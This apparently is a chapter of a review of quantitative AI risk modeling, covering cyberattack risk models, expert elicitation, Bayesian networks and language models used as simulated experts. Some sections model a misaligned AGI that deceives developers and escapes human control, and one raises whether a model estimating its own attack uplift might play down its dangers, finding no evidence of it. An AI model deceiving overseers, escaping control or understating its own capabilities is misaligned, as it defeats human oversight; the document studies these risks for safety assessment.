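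The ranges represent the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly harm and exclude chance variation from year to year. Suppose all the experts agree that an attack costing $2 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $20 million a year, and because the experts agree, the simulation would return $20 million every time. It would give no chance of harm above $1 billion, when the true chance is 1% a year. This is a serious limitation for a law like SB 53, which is about the chance of a very damaging event. The researchers recommend modeling such extreme outcomes separately.

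The cyber models also leave out how defenders will react, on the grounds that attackers usually adopt new technology faster. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI system's dangerous abilities, despite any safeguards its developer has added. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets such access. The multiplier should apply only to the uplift, because attackers without AI would still cause the baseline harm. In the invented example, a 50% chance of access would give 10 + 0.5 × 15.9, or about $18 million.

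One of the nine scenarios covers criminals who steal login details and sell them. Its model needs another to complete it, because much of the damage comes later, when a buyer uses the details in an attack. The team roughly estimated that damage for ransomware attacks only, and suggests connecting the model to one of its ransomware models in future. Until then, adding the two models' totals together could count some losses twice.

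### Deciding whether a threshold is crossed

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the extra cyber losses from an AI system as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and compares them with a statutory benchmark of $1 billion, to determine which release conditions would keep the losses below it. The calculation treats the extra attacks as a fraction of existing attacks, so the result depends on the size of existing losses, for which the paper uses baselines from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI added 0.5% to losses, for example, the extra harm would be $500 million with the lowest baseline, which is below the benchmark, and $5 billion with the highest, which is above it.

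The Bayesian network proposed in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* could output the probabilities that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, instead of a sum of money. The paper's sample threshold concerns whether AI is changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope, or changing the threat rapidly or dramatically. The network has nodes for defensive measures as well as for AI's abilities, so a modeler can ask which defense would reduce the risk most. SaferAI's models account for the strength of defenses only implicitly, in the probabilities of success.

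Phishing shows why a model should include defense as well as offense. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which automated, personalized phishing emails had a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for traditional ones. In a model of offense alone, the danger would more than quadruple. But in the same study, an AI system detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If every email first had to get past a filter that good, people would click on only about 0.0275 × 0.54, or 1.5%, of those sent. The real figure might be higher, since emails that get past the filter may also be unusually convincing, and many organizations will not have such a filter.

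The network can combine an expert's judgment with later data by treating the judgment as a number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert puts a probability at 30%, and the modeler gives this the weight of 20 observations. If the event then happens in 40 of 80 real cases, the new estimate is (6 + 40) / 100 = 46%. The more weight the modeler gives the expert's judgment, the more data it takes to change the estimate.

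Test results would enter this network as evidence about the state of a node, such as whether an AI system's output is as good as an expert's. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into the network's probabilities. They also have not built a full model. Their illustrative phishing network ends at whether an employee opens a malicious email, well before any loss to the company or society.

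Even with a complete network, people would still have to make two decisions. They would have to set the threshold for "intolerable" risk, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society rather than statistics. They would also have to decide how probable that state must be before a company delays a release. A 5% chance of intolerable risk might seem acceptable to the company but outrageous to its neighbors.

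### Reporting risk in bands

SaferAI's modelers and the builders of a threshold network both start with a danger they have already identified. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about dangers that nobody has thought to examine. Their framework adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace. An assessor works through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances (what its environment lets it do). The assessor then traces pathways forward from these features to effects on society, and backward from possible social harms to the features that could enable them.

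This covers much more than economic loss from cyberattacks, including harms that grow as they spread through connected institutions and dangers that arise only when two abilities combine. But it also produces a very large number of pathways, and Murray and colleagues warn that choosing scenarios could be overwhelming.

Wisakanto and colleagues avoid precise probabilities because there is too little historical data to support them. Assessors instead place likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude, and a tool combines the results into a report card. In Murray and colleagues' summary of the method, the likelihood of a scenario is the product of three probabilities: that the AI system has a capability, that someone misuses that capability if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm.

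Bands prevent false precision, but errors can still multiply when the probabilities are combined. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, which multiply to 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. If the first is about right but each of the other two could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, the product could be anywhere from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 125. If each band covers a factor of ten, that range includes parts of three bands. Bands can also hide changes, because a risk that rises from 2% to 8% stays in the same band, even though a smaller rise from 9% to 11% would move it up one.

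The report card gives the total risk from an AI system, whereas SaferAI's method measures the increase in risk compared with a world without AI. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues notes that recent attacks in which AI played no part will be increasingly hard to find, so total risk may become the more practical measure.

The two frameworks also interpret a failed test differently. SaferAI's calculation treats the hardest task an AI system completes as the limit of its ability, and experts assume it will usually fail at anything harder. Wisakanto and colleagues treat test results as a minimum, because testers may not have found the best way to use the system. If they are right, SaferAI's method will tend to underestimate the harm whenever a new AI system can do more than its testers got it to do.

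## How parameters were obtained from human specialists

There is no data on how often ransomware gangs would succeed with the help of AI systems that don't exist yet, or on how governments would behave during a fast takeoff. Modelers estimate such parameters through elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining judgments, often probabilities, from experts. Jackson and colleagues point out that researchers have used expert judgment in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies. But collecting it takes a lot of time and money, and experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from.

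AI risk modelers have obtained their parameters in very different ways. The MTAIR team made careful plans to question experts. Others took numbers from what experts had already written, or supplied their own. SaferAI recruited cybersecurity specialists and asked each of them for hundreds of numbers.

### MTAIR's card-sorting task

The MTAIR team's map does not contain experts' probabilities, although the team wrote at length about consulting experts. When the team described its plans, it had tried its methods only on its own members, and the task it described in detail did not involve giving numbers.

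Modelers usually show experts a graph, correct it until the experts accept it, ask for a probability distribution for each variable, perhaps average the answers, and run a Monte Carlo simulation. This works well in a field where people agree on what matters, but the team thought AI safety was not ready for it. There is little point asking when HLMI will arrive if experts define it differently or think the concept makes no sense. Researchers also disagreed about what counts as a mesa-optimizer. People who had never worried about mesa-optimizers might be unable to answer questions about them, and losing their answers would bias the results.

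The team adapted pile sorting, a technique from sociology and anthropology. Each participant receives a set of movable cards, each with a term related to AI or AI safety, and groups them in whatever way seems useful while explaining their reasons and doubts. Participants can add cards for missing terms and copy a card that belongs in several groups. An interviewer asks what the terms mean to them, how the cards in a group are related, and whether other people would agree. The team planned to compare the final arrangements and its notes on the conversations across experts.

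Card sorting could show that two researchers who both talk about "alignment" have different problems in mind, before anyone averages their probabilities. But the team had found no clear way to present the results except through long discussion, because the standard methods of analysis suit clearer questions and simpler sorts. Turning the piles of cards into a Bayesian network would also take much more work. A participant may put two cards in the same pile because one causes the other, because they are rival explanations, or just because the participant read about both in the same book.

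### Choosing experts and discounting their answers

The team expected to consult AI safety researchers about disputed definitions. It wanted to ask several groups of specialists many of its other questions to see whether their answers differed. It thought the best sources were people at the forefront of a field, who also have the least time to spare.

Specialists who are good at research aren't necessarily good at forecasting. The team saw good reasons to think generalist forecasters are better at setting probabilities, and was interested in combining the two groups. A specialist could explain how something might happen, and forecasters could then estimate how likely it is.

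An expert's answer could also change the graph. An expert who is asked how fast hardware will improve might reply that it depends on whether AI speeds up economic growth before HLMI arrives, and give a different distribution for each case. The modelers would then know to add an arrow from growth to hardware.

The team also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", which are reasons to doubt the whole exercise rather than a particular part of it. Examples are the unreliability of long-term forecasts and of elicitation itself, errors in the model's structure, badly chosen historical comparisons, cognitive biases, and possibilities nobody has thought of. Suppose the detailed model gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a user has 60% confidence in the model and would otherwise say 5%. The combined figure is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%. The user still needs a basis for the 5%, and if the experts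 had already allowed for the poor record of long-term forecasts in their answers, the calculation would count the same doubt twice.

Later work used this idea more than it used the card sorting. The project's 2023 model allows for general reasons for distrust. The team had planned to collect numbers from outside experts for the 2021 map, but neither the 2023 model nor the later workshop supplied them.

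### Turning published arguments into numbers

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) modeled a published dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who is the more optimistic of the two. They assigned probabilities representing each man's views to ASI-PATH, a fault tree that Barrett and Baum had left without probabilities. They covered three points of disagreement: whether people can tell what values an AI holds, whether they can give it values they would approve of, and whether it might develop such values by itself. The estimated risk depended heavily on whose views they used.

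This approach lets a reader change one judgment at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pessimist gives a probability of 0.8 that people fail to make an AI's goals safe, and 0.9 that the AI then fails to make them safe itself. The chance that both happen is 0.72. An optimist who gives 0.3 for each gets 0.09. If the pessimist accepted only the optimist's first number, the result would be 0.27, and with only the second it would be 0.24. Either change would remove most of the gap between them. But someone has to convert the essays into probabilities, and another reader might choose quite different ones.

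A specialist in reasoning under uncertainty, who claimed no expertise in AI, built a more detailed Bayesian network on the same general plan. It estimates the chance that a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes an existential catastrophe. The structure borrows from criminal law. The AGI needs the means (enough power), a motive (misaligned goals) and an opportunity (the ability to escape human control), and somebody has to build it. The network has 11 variables, five of which have no arrows pointing to them:

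| Variable | Central value for 2070 |
|---|---|
| A workable AGI design exists | 65% |
| The necessary hardware is affordable | 65% |
| The systems that the AGI is connected to would let it cause a catastrophe | 20% |
| Developers cannot recognize the AGI's dangerous features | 50% |
| Developers do not understand the system they put it into | 40% |

The first two values follow published analyses by Carlsmith and Cotra. The modeler chose the others after considering arguments in both directions.

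The result for 2070 is short enough to work out by hand. A workable design, affordable hardware and vulnerable systems occur together with probability 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.0845. The AGI then has misaligned goals with probability 0.8 if developers do not understand the system they put it into, and 0.6 if they do. The same two numbers apply to escaping control, so the chance of both is

0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.6² = 0.472

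Developers who cannot see these dangers still want the AGI with probability 0.8, but those who can see them want it with probability only 0.01, which averages to 0.405. If they want it, they succeed in building it with probability 0.95, and a catastrophe follows with probability 0.95. If they don't, the corresponding figures are 0.5 and 0.1. This gives

0.405 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.595 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.395

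Multiplying the three results gives 1.6%. The published simulation, which drew its inputs from distributions 10,000 times for each year, gave 1.68%, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points.

Multiplying the overall probabilities of the conditions as if they were independent would give about 0.5%, a third of the network's answer. The network's answer is higher because its arrows represent how a workable design makes power, misalignment, escape and construction all more likely.

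The modeler labeled each conditional probability as following from logic, drawing on existing analyses, or serving as a placeholder until experts had studied it. This is good practice, because readers can see which estimates most need checking. The modeler calls the incentive figures speculative, for example. If rivalry led developers to want a visibly dangerous AGI half the time, instead of 1% of the time, the risk would rise from 1.6% to 2.4%. Someone who studies arms races or corporate competition would be a better judge of the incentive figure than a specialist in probability.

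### Building the network as a group

One person chose all the arrows in that network. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for a group to choose a network's arrows together, even if its members have never built a Bayesian network. BARD stands for Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

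Many elicitations use this method only to fill in numbers on a graph somebody else has drawn, but BARD groups also use it to draw the graph. The group builds its network in small steps on a shared online platform, with short courses and help on demand, and then uses the network to reason about the problem. The software helps explain the results, and templates help the group write its report. In initial experiments, BARD improved people's reasoning on suitable problems, and the benefits of building a network and of working together seemed to be additive.

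For a model like MTAIR, BARD would serve some of the same purposes as card sorting, but it would also produce a network that can calculate probabilities. If half the group wants an arrow from takeoff speed to alignment and the other half doesn't, they can argue about it before anyone sets a probability. BARD can't guarantee that they will agree, and people who reject each other's basic concepts may need two networks.

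### How SaferAI questioned cybersecurity experts

SaferAI asked people who work in the field for numerical estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of one step in a cyberattack, the creation and deployment of malware by a criminal group. The researchers told participants that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. They then described five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty and asked, for each one, how likely the group would be to succeed if that task were the hardest its AI system could solve.

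The team invited twenty experts, of whom eleven accepted and seven completed the two-hour online workshop. It later excluded two people's answers because they had misunderstood the question. For each task, participants had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise it. These are the answers for the fourth task, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours:

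| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Members of Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI system that could solve such a task would help them a lot. Group B thought that hacking puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real malware involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. The groups had already discussed three easier tasks before making their first estimates. With only five people, this pattern could be due to chance, but it suggests that an expert's answer may depend partly on who else is in the group.

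The five final answers average 48%, but nobody gave that figure and neither group's argument supports it. Murray and colleagues conclude that the greatest uncertainty may be about which tests are meaningful for the real world, rather than how AI systems perform on them. That seems right for this pilot, because everyone had the same test results and a more precise score would not have settled their disagreement.

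The full study, on ransomware attacks against small companies, was much more demanding. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The organizers gave them as much background as possible, including historical rates, incident reports and similar past cases. An AI system counted as able to solve a task if it succeeded more than nine times out of ten. Participants were supposed to infer what else such a system could do, not just consider the skills the task requires.

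For each parameter and each task, an expert gave four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Letting experts choose their own level of confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence. With ten parameters and five tasks, each expert gave 200 numbers, along with written reasons. The experts then met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and went through the estimates a second time. One model done this way can take up to a month of part-time work, which helps explain why SaferAI used simulated experts for the other eight.

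### From four answers to a distribution

To run the simulation, the team had to turn each set of four numbers into a probability distribution. For probabilities it used the Beta distribution, which covers only values from 0 to 1. The height of the curve at a value *p* is proportional to

*p*^(α−1) × (1 − *p*)^(β−1)

where α and β control its shape. A computer searches for values of α and β that fit the expert's answers. The team treated the best guess as the peak of the curve, because people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value rather than the average.

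Suppose an expert's best guess is 30%, and the expert is 80% confident that the true value is between 17% and 51%. A Beta distribution with α = 4 and β = 8 fits these answers closely. Its peak is at 30%, and about 80% of the area under the curve is within that range. Its average is α / (α + β) = 4/12, or 33%, which is higher than the best guess because the range extends further above 30% than below it.

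In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every parameter from that expert's distributions. This matters because experts who expect AI to help with one step often expect it to help with others. If one expert gives two steps a probability of 0.2 each and another gives them 0.8 each, the chance that both steps succeed is 0.04 according to the first expert and 0.64 according to the second, for an average of 0.34. Averaging the experts' answers for each step first would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and hide their disagreement.

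Within each expert's answers, however, the simulation still draws the parameters independently. An expert who has underestimated the number of attackers may also have underestimated how often they attack, and the model does not allow for this. Jackson and colleagues consider the independence assumption common but rarely justified. Replacing it takes a lot of work, because ten parameters form 45 pairs, and somebody might have to estimate a correlation for each pair.

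### How far the nine experts disagreed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues note that part of the difference between quantities and probabilities may be mathematical, because a probability can't exceed 1 while a damage estimate has no upper limit.

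They also tested whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between how wide the expert's ranges were and how far the best guesses were from the group's average. An expert who gives wide ranges for unusual answers and narrow ones for ordinary answers would score close to 1. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. The test measures consistency, not accuracy, since an expert with an unusual answer and a narrow range might know something that the others don't.

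Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value only a third as large as the baseline for a world without AI, apparently having ignored it. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks, as if the AI system's capability made no difference. With nine experts, each person's answers account for a ninth of the simulation's runs, so a single misreading can noticeably change the result.

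### Asking about the outcome directly

This approach assumes that experts estimate the parts of a risk more accurately than the whole. In 2026, a critic challenged SaferAI on this assumption in a public discussion. He thought it would be more accurate to show cybersecurity experts a new AI system, explain everything it can do, and ask them how much damage they expect it to cause each year. The experts would then have much more information than just the hardest benchmark task the system can solve.

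His other main argument was that multiplying the parts leaves out important reactions. If AI makes attacks very profitable, attacks may increase sharply. If losses become severe, companies will spend more on defense and governments may step in. Defenders might also use AI to fix their own software first. An expert who estimates total damage can account for all these reactions, at least roughly, while a formula covers only those its designers included.

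SaferAI's researchers replied that participants in their workshops had found narrow questions easier to think about and easier to agree on. The critic objected to the second point because experts who agree on all the parts but disagree about the total must disagree about how the parts fit together. The organizers' formula then hides that disagreement instead of resolving it. He is right, and the remedy is to ask the experts about the formula too, as BARD does.

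Some experimental evidence supports breaking questions down. SaferAI's researchers cited a standard textbook on elicitation, which cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence that detailed questions produce better judgments than asking for the overall distribution alone. But they acknowledged that these studies were old and might not apply to their kind of model. They also said it was unclear whether easier questions still improve the result once a formula has combined the answers.

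Multiplying experts' estimates of separate factors may be less accurate than asking them to estimate the result directly if their errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose a model multiplies four factors, and experts are typically wrong by a factor of two on each. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four. If they all go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. A direct estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of eight would be less accurate than the product in the first case but more accurate in the second.

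SaferAI's account of its method recognizes this trade-off. Detailed questions are easier to answer and to match to a benchmark, but Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed model will miss some routes to success that an expert might have allowed for in a broad estimate. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer narrow questions, so the combined result may not describe any attack that could really happen. In the 2026 discussion, however, SaferAI's researchers argued that a broad question leaves even more room for experts to imagine different things. The pilot showed that people can easily misread even a narrow question.

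Neither side had compared the two methods on AI risk, though SaferAI's researchers agreed it would be interesting to try. A useful first step would be to ask each expert for both the parts and the total, in random order. If an expert's parts multiply to $20 million a year but the direct estimate is $200 million, the expert may be thinking of something the formula leaves out, or may have found the total hard to judge. Discussing the difference could be more useful than either number, though it wouldn't show which estimate was closer to the truth.

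The specialists' estimates are easier to test against events one step at a time. SaferAI hopes to register predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people with particular hacking tasks. Such a trial could show within weeks that an estimate for one step was badly wrong. Estimates of total damage are harder to test because AI systems, attackers and defenses all change from year to year, and many attacks never become public.

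Asking experts about the separate parts of a risk model is useful for more than accuracy. A single damage figure doesn't help a company decide which defense to strengthen. SaferAI's researchers argued that their model shows where the risk comes from and makes disagreements clear, and MTAIR had similar aims for its card sorting. The critic accepted that predictions are easier to check when experts explain them, perhaps with explicit models. He wanted experts to use the narrow estimates to inform a broader judgment of the total, rather than let a fixed formula determine it. For now his approach seems better for estimating total losses, though the separate estimates still show more clearly what experts disagree about.

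## Language models as extractors of arguments and as simulated experts

Questioning human experts and mapping arguments by hand are slow, so some researchers use language models for parts of this work. A language model can turn a written argument into a network or answer the modelers' questions in place of an expert.

### Turning Carlsmith's argument into a network

AMTAIR (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling) is an attempt to automate what the MTAIR team did by hand. The master's thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes how the system uses language models such as GPT-4 and Claude in two stages.

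In the first stage, the language model reads a text and writes an indented list of its claims, with each cause below its effect. For Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, the list starts with existential catastrophe and has human disempowerment on the next line. A person can correct this list before the model estimates any probabilities. The software then identifies the probabilities needed for a Bayesian network and writes a question for each one. In the second stage, the language model answers the questions, and ordinary software builds the network from the answers.

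Carlsmith's argument became a network of 23 variables and 29 arrows, which required answers to more than 100 questions. These are the answers for the decision to deploy a system that may be misaligned:

| Incentives to build it | AI deceives people | Probability of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 90% |
| Strong | No | 75% |
| Weak | Yes | 60% |
| Weak | No | 30% |

According to the thesis chapter *AMTAIR*, the language model used Carlsmith's own estimates where he gave them and inferred reasonable values elsewhere. But the published prompt for the second stage has slots for the questions and the list of claims but not for Carlsmith's text. Unless the model received the text in some other way, it had to recall the estimates in his report from its training data or generate its own. The published excerpts don't mark which numbers are Carlsmith's.

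If a probability is still missing, the software fills in the most noncommittal value, which is 50% for a yes-or-no variable. This could be a huge overestimate for a rare event, although Meyer calls it conservative.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. The network assigns existential catastrophe an overall probability of 5%, but it assigns human disempowerment a probability of 20.8%, and catastrophe given disempowerment a probability of 95%. The last two figures imply that the probability of catastrophe is about 20% (0.208 × 0.95).

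A much simpler example in the thesis, about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, has a similar problem. Its table gives a probability of 0.448 that the sprinkler is on and 0.322 that the grass is wet. The table's own conditional probabilities imply 0.322 for the sprinkler and about 0.45 for the grass, so the two figures seem to be swapped. Meyer cites each variable's probabilities adding up to 1 as a sign of coherence. Both faulty examples pass that test because it doesn't check whether the probabilities of different variables are consistent with each other.

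### Comparing policies

Once an argument is represented as a network, a user can model a policy by changing some of the network's probabilities. Meyer's example is a law that requires developers to show that a system is safe before they deploy it. The law lowers the probability that somebody deploys a misaligned system from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5% to about 1.2%.

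The estimated cut of roughly three quarters comes mostly from the assumption that the law would be 80% to 90% effective, which Meyer bases loosely on regulation in other fields. The contradiction in the network also affects how much risk remains after the cut. If the starting risk is 20%, the same proportional cut leaves almost 5%, which is the risk the thesis gives for a world *without* the law.

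This kind of comparison also requires every arrow to run from cause to effect. AMTAIR's first prompt instructs the language model to find causal relationships, but many arguments about AI contain relationships that aren't causal. For example, MTAIR has an arrow from AI's arrival date to the number of missing breakthroughs. If AMTAIR treated that arrow as causal, a policy that delayed AI would appear to increase the number of missing breakthroughs.

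### What the human check showed

Two people with experience in formal logic independently did by hand what AMTAIR does, using a different paper, which discusses how present-day AI might contribute to existential risk. They drew nearly the same graph, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points, for example on how likely nuclear conflict is if AI has compromised political decision-making. The paper used words like "may", which one reader might translate as 40% and another as 70%.

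Each person needed four to six hours, whereas AMTAIR processed the paper in under two minutes. But the thesis gives no score for how closely AMTAIR's networks matched the human ones. It reports high agreement on the main chain of Carlsmith's argument and more variation on minor factors, and it leaves systematic testing to future work. The thesis also mentions 70% to 80% structural accuracy, but only as a guess at what would make the system useful. The best evidence from this exercise is therefore that people can agree on an argument's structure while disagreeing widely about its probabilities, which is a good reason to keep the two stages separate.

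Meyer acknowledges in the thesis that the system tends to miss unstated assumptions, nested conditions, and what "this approach" refers to when several approaches were described three paragraphs earlier. The *Discussion* chapter gives the example of a sentence saying that current methods might achieve alignment but that economic incentives make technical solutions insufficient. AMTAIR might extract one claim about alignment and another about incentives but miss the sentence's main point, which is how the two are connected.

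Meyer replies that the realistic alternative is usually no formal model, since people rarely take the time to map a long argument. Failures can also be informative, because the system often makes mistakes where the original text is ambiguous. This is a fair defense of using AMTAIR to produce first drafts, but a weaker defense of the policy figures, which depend on the probabilities that human readers could not agree on.

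### Probabilities from news reports

Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026), in *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, use a language model to label news reports rather than to estimate probabilities. Their system collects reports of AI incidents from an OECD archive and removes duplicates. The language model then labels each report with details such as the type of AI system, its purpose, the hazard and the people at risk. After a person checks the labels, a program counts them and turns the counts into a probabilistic model that users can query.

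The researchers tested three small language models on 100 reports that they had labeled by hand, and chose Google's gemma3 for its precision and the quality of its explanations. In one sample result, the model places facial recognition in the EU AI Act's "unacceptable" risk category with probability 0.333, "high" with 0.167, "limited" with 0.167 and "minimal" with 0.333. As few as six reports could produce those fractions. A sample rule issues a warning when the "unacceptable" share is at least 30%, so with six reports, reclassifying one of the "unacceptable" ones could switch the warning off.

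Such a number is also easy to misread. A third of the *reported incidents* involving facial recognition fell into the worst category, but this share doesn't measure how often facial recognition causes harm, because newspapers don't report the millions of uneventful uses. So another module that needed the probability of an incident could not use the figure.

The paper also reverses a conditional probability in its formula for links between hazards. It defines the probability of a source given a target as the number of reports containing both, divided by the number containing the source, but this gives the probability of the target given the source. For example, if poor training appears in 50 reports, unfair rejection of job applicants in 10, and both in 5, then poor training appears in 50% of the reports of unfair rejection, but the formula gives 10%.

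Fumagalli and colleagues present their system as a demonstration and acknowledge that a small or biased set of news stories would distort the results. They propose adding more sources, including expert reports, and testing larger language models.

### How SaferAI simulated its experts

SaferAI's cyberattack models used instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as simulated experts, each with one of five invented professional profiles. One profile in Murray and colleagues' account of the method describes the leader of a team that attacks large companies, with their permission, to test their defenses. It emphasizes stealth and what works in practice.

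The model first analyzes a benchmark task and describes how an AI system able to solve it would help an attacker. It then considers the lowest and highest plausible values, checks for overconfidence and underconfidence, and compares its answer with what usually happens in the real world. A second round of estimates did not noticeably improve the results, so the team used only one round. A human cybersecurity expert then checked all the estimates of AI's effect for implausible values.

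The team had tested an earlier version in a technical report by Quarks and colleagues (2025). According to Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts in that version could recognize which Cybench tasks were harder, expected more capable AI to help attackers more, and responded sensibly when the attackers or defenders became stronger. The final version did not always expect more capable AI to help attackers more. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues found that it sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, even though its instructions said that the AI system could also do all the easier ones. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily, perhaps partly because they saw all the tasks at once.

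### Which humans they agree with

The Quarks report also compared simulated experts with the two groups in SaferAI's malware pilot and found that they closely matched one group. The team later said its simulated experts resembled the more conservative humans, so this was apparently Group B, which doubted that AI would help criminals much.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the pilot in *Scalable Delphi* with panels of five simulated experts and got a different match. Their GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by an average of 5 percentage points. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B on average. A panel using Claude Opus 4.1 gave even higher estimates. Different language models thus seem to have matched opposite sides of the human dispute, and a modeler could report "agreement with experts" in either case.

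Even perfect agreement between language models and human experts would not show that the estimates were accurate, because the experts may be wrong and nobody knows the true probabilities. Language models are trained on much of what experts read and write, so their agreement with experts is weaker evidence than agreement between people who reached the same answer separately.

### Tests against known results

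The best reply to this objection is to test simulated experts on questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. They used Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, a set of 1,507 software flaws for which an AI system must write working demonstrations. These are the average errors, in percentage points:

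| Benchmark | Guessing the average of the other scores | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 12.3 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Cybench | 20.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| CyberGym | 16.7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The correlations between estimates and true scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The models are unlikely to have memorized the published scores for two of the benchmarks, because those benchmarks came out after the models' training data ended.

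The BountyBench correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark mixes three kinds of task, and AI systems find it much harder to find a flaw than to repair one. Estimates based on that difference alone would produce a fairly high correlation. Within each kind of task, the correlation averaged 0.71.

When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Restoring the system names accounted for most of the recovery, while describing the benchmark made little difference. Lorenz and Fritz reasonably take this as evidence that the panels respond to relevant information. But it also shows how much the panels' estimates depended on prior information about particular AI systems, such as which ones are newer or stronger. That information is little help in estimating how many ransomware gangs there will be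 next year.

SaferAI's simulated and human experts also differed most on counts of this kind. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, their panels' probabilities were close to the human experts', but Opus 4.1 predicted much larger increases in the number of attackers and attempts than GPT-5.1 did. The bias therefore varies with the language model, so no single adjustment can correct for it.

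### Five profiles are not five experts

Changing the language model matters more than changing the profile. In the repeated ransomware study, initial estimates differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between profiles on the same model, and by 4.8 between models given the same profile. After the panels discussed their estimates, the difference between profiles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Measuring uncertainty by the final spread within one panel would have missed most of the disagreement. The individual ranges were also unreliable. In the benchmark tests, they contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

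Using several language models helps, but they can make the same mistake. In the ransomware study, the panels had to estimate how much a victim pays *if* it pays. The background material gave a typical payment of $550,000 and the share of victims who pay as 30%. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied these figures and started from $165,000. A risk model that later applied the 30% would count it twice.

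Eight of the ten simulated experts, run on models from two companies, used the same wrong starting point. Lorenz and Fritz noticed because the results were well below the human estimates, and they found the cause in the experts' written reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median. Most of SaferAI's cyberattack models had no human estimates for comparison, so a similar mistake there would have been much harder to spot.

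Shared errors are especially troublesome in a modular model because one language model can fill in every module. If its estimates for safety research, corporate rivalry and government action all rest on the assumption that AI progress will be gradual, they will fit together well, and the modeler may take this as a sign that the modular model is sound. Human specialists from the three fields would be more likely to disagree, which would at least show that the assumption was in doubt.

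SaferAI tested its method's consistency by taking AI systems with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench and asking for estimates based on each score. The two estimates were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other, and Murray and colleagues concluded that the method was internally consistent. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because they could both be wrong by a similar amount in the same direction.

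### AI systems that help to assess themselves

SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate how much AI would help attackers. It also used Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on Cybench, where it solved 55% of the tasks, to represent the best AI available at the time. In the parts of the risk models that depended on Cybench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in effect estimating its own usefulness to attackers. Language models also ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, although a human expert checked part of the ranking.

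Claude's estimates were lower than the human ones. Ordinary caution, ignorance of its own abilities or a tendency to play down its dangers could each produce this result, and there is no evidence that Claude deliberately gave low estimates. An outsider would have good reason to object if a company used such estimates to decide whether to release the system that made them.

In the benchmark tests, two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, so a regulator would not have to depend on a model from the company whose system it was assessing. Using another company's model would remove the direct conflict of interest, but not the errors that models share because they learned from similar text.

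### What the low cost makes possible

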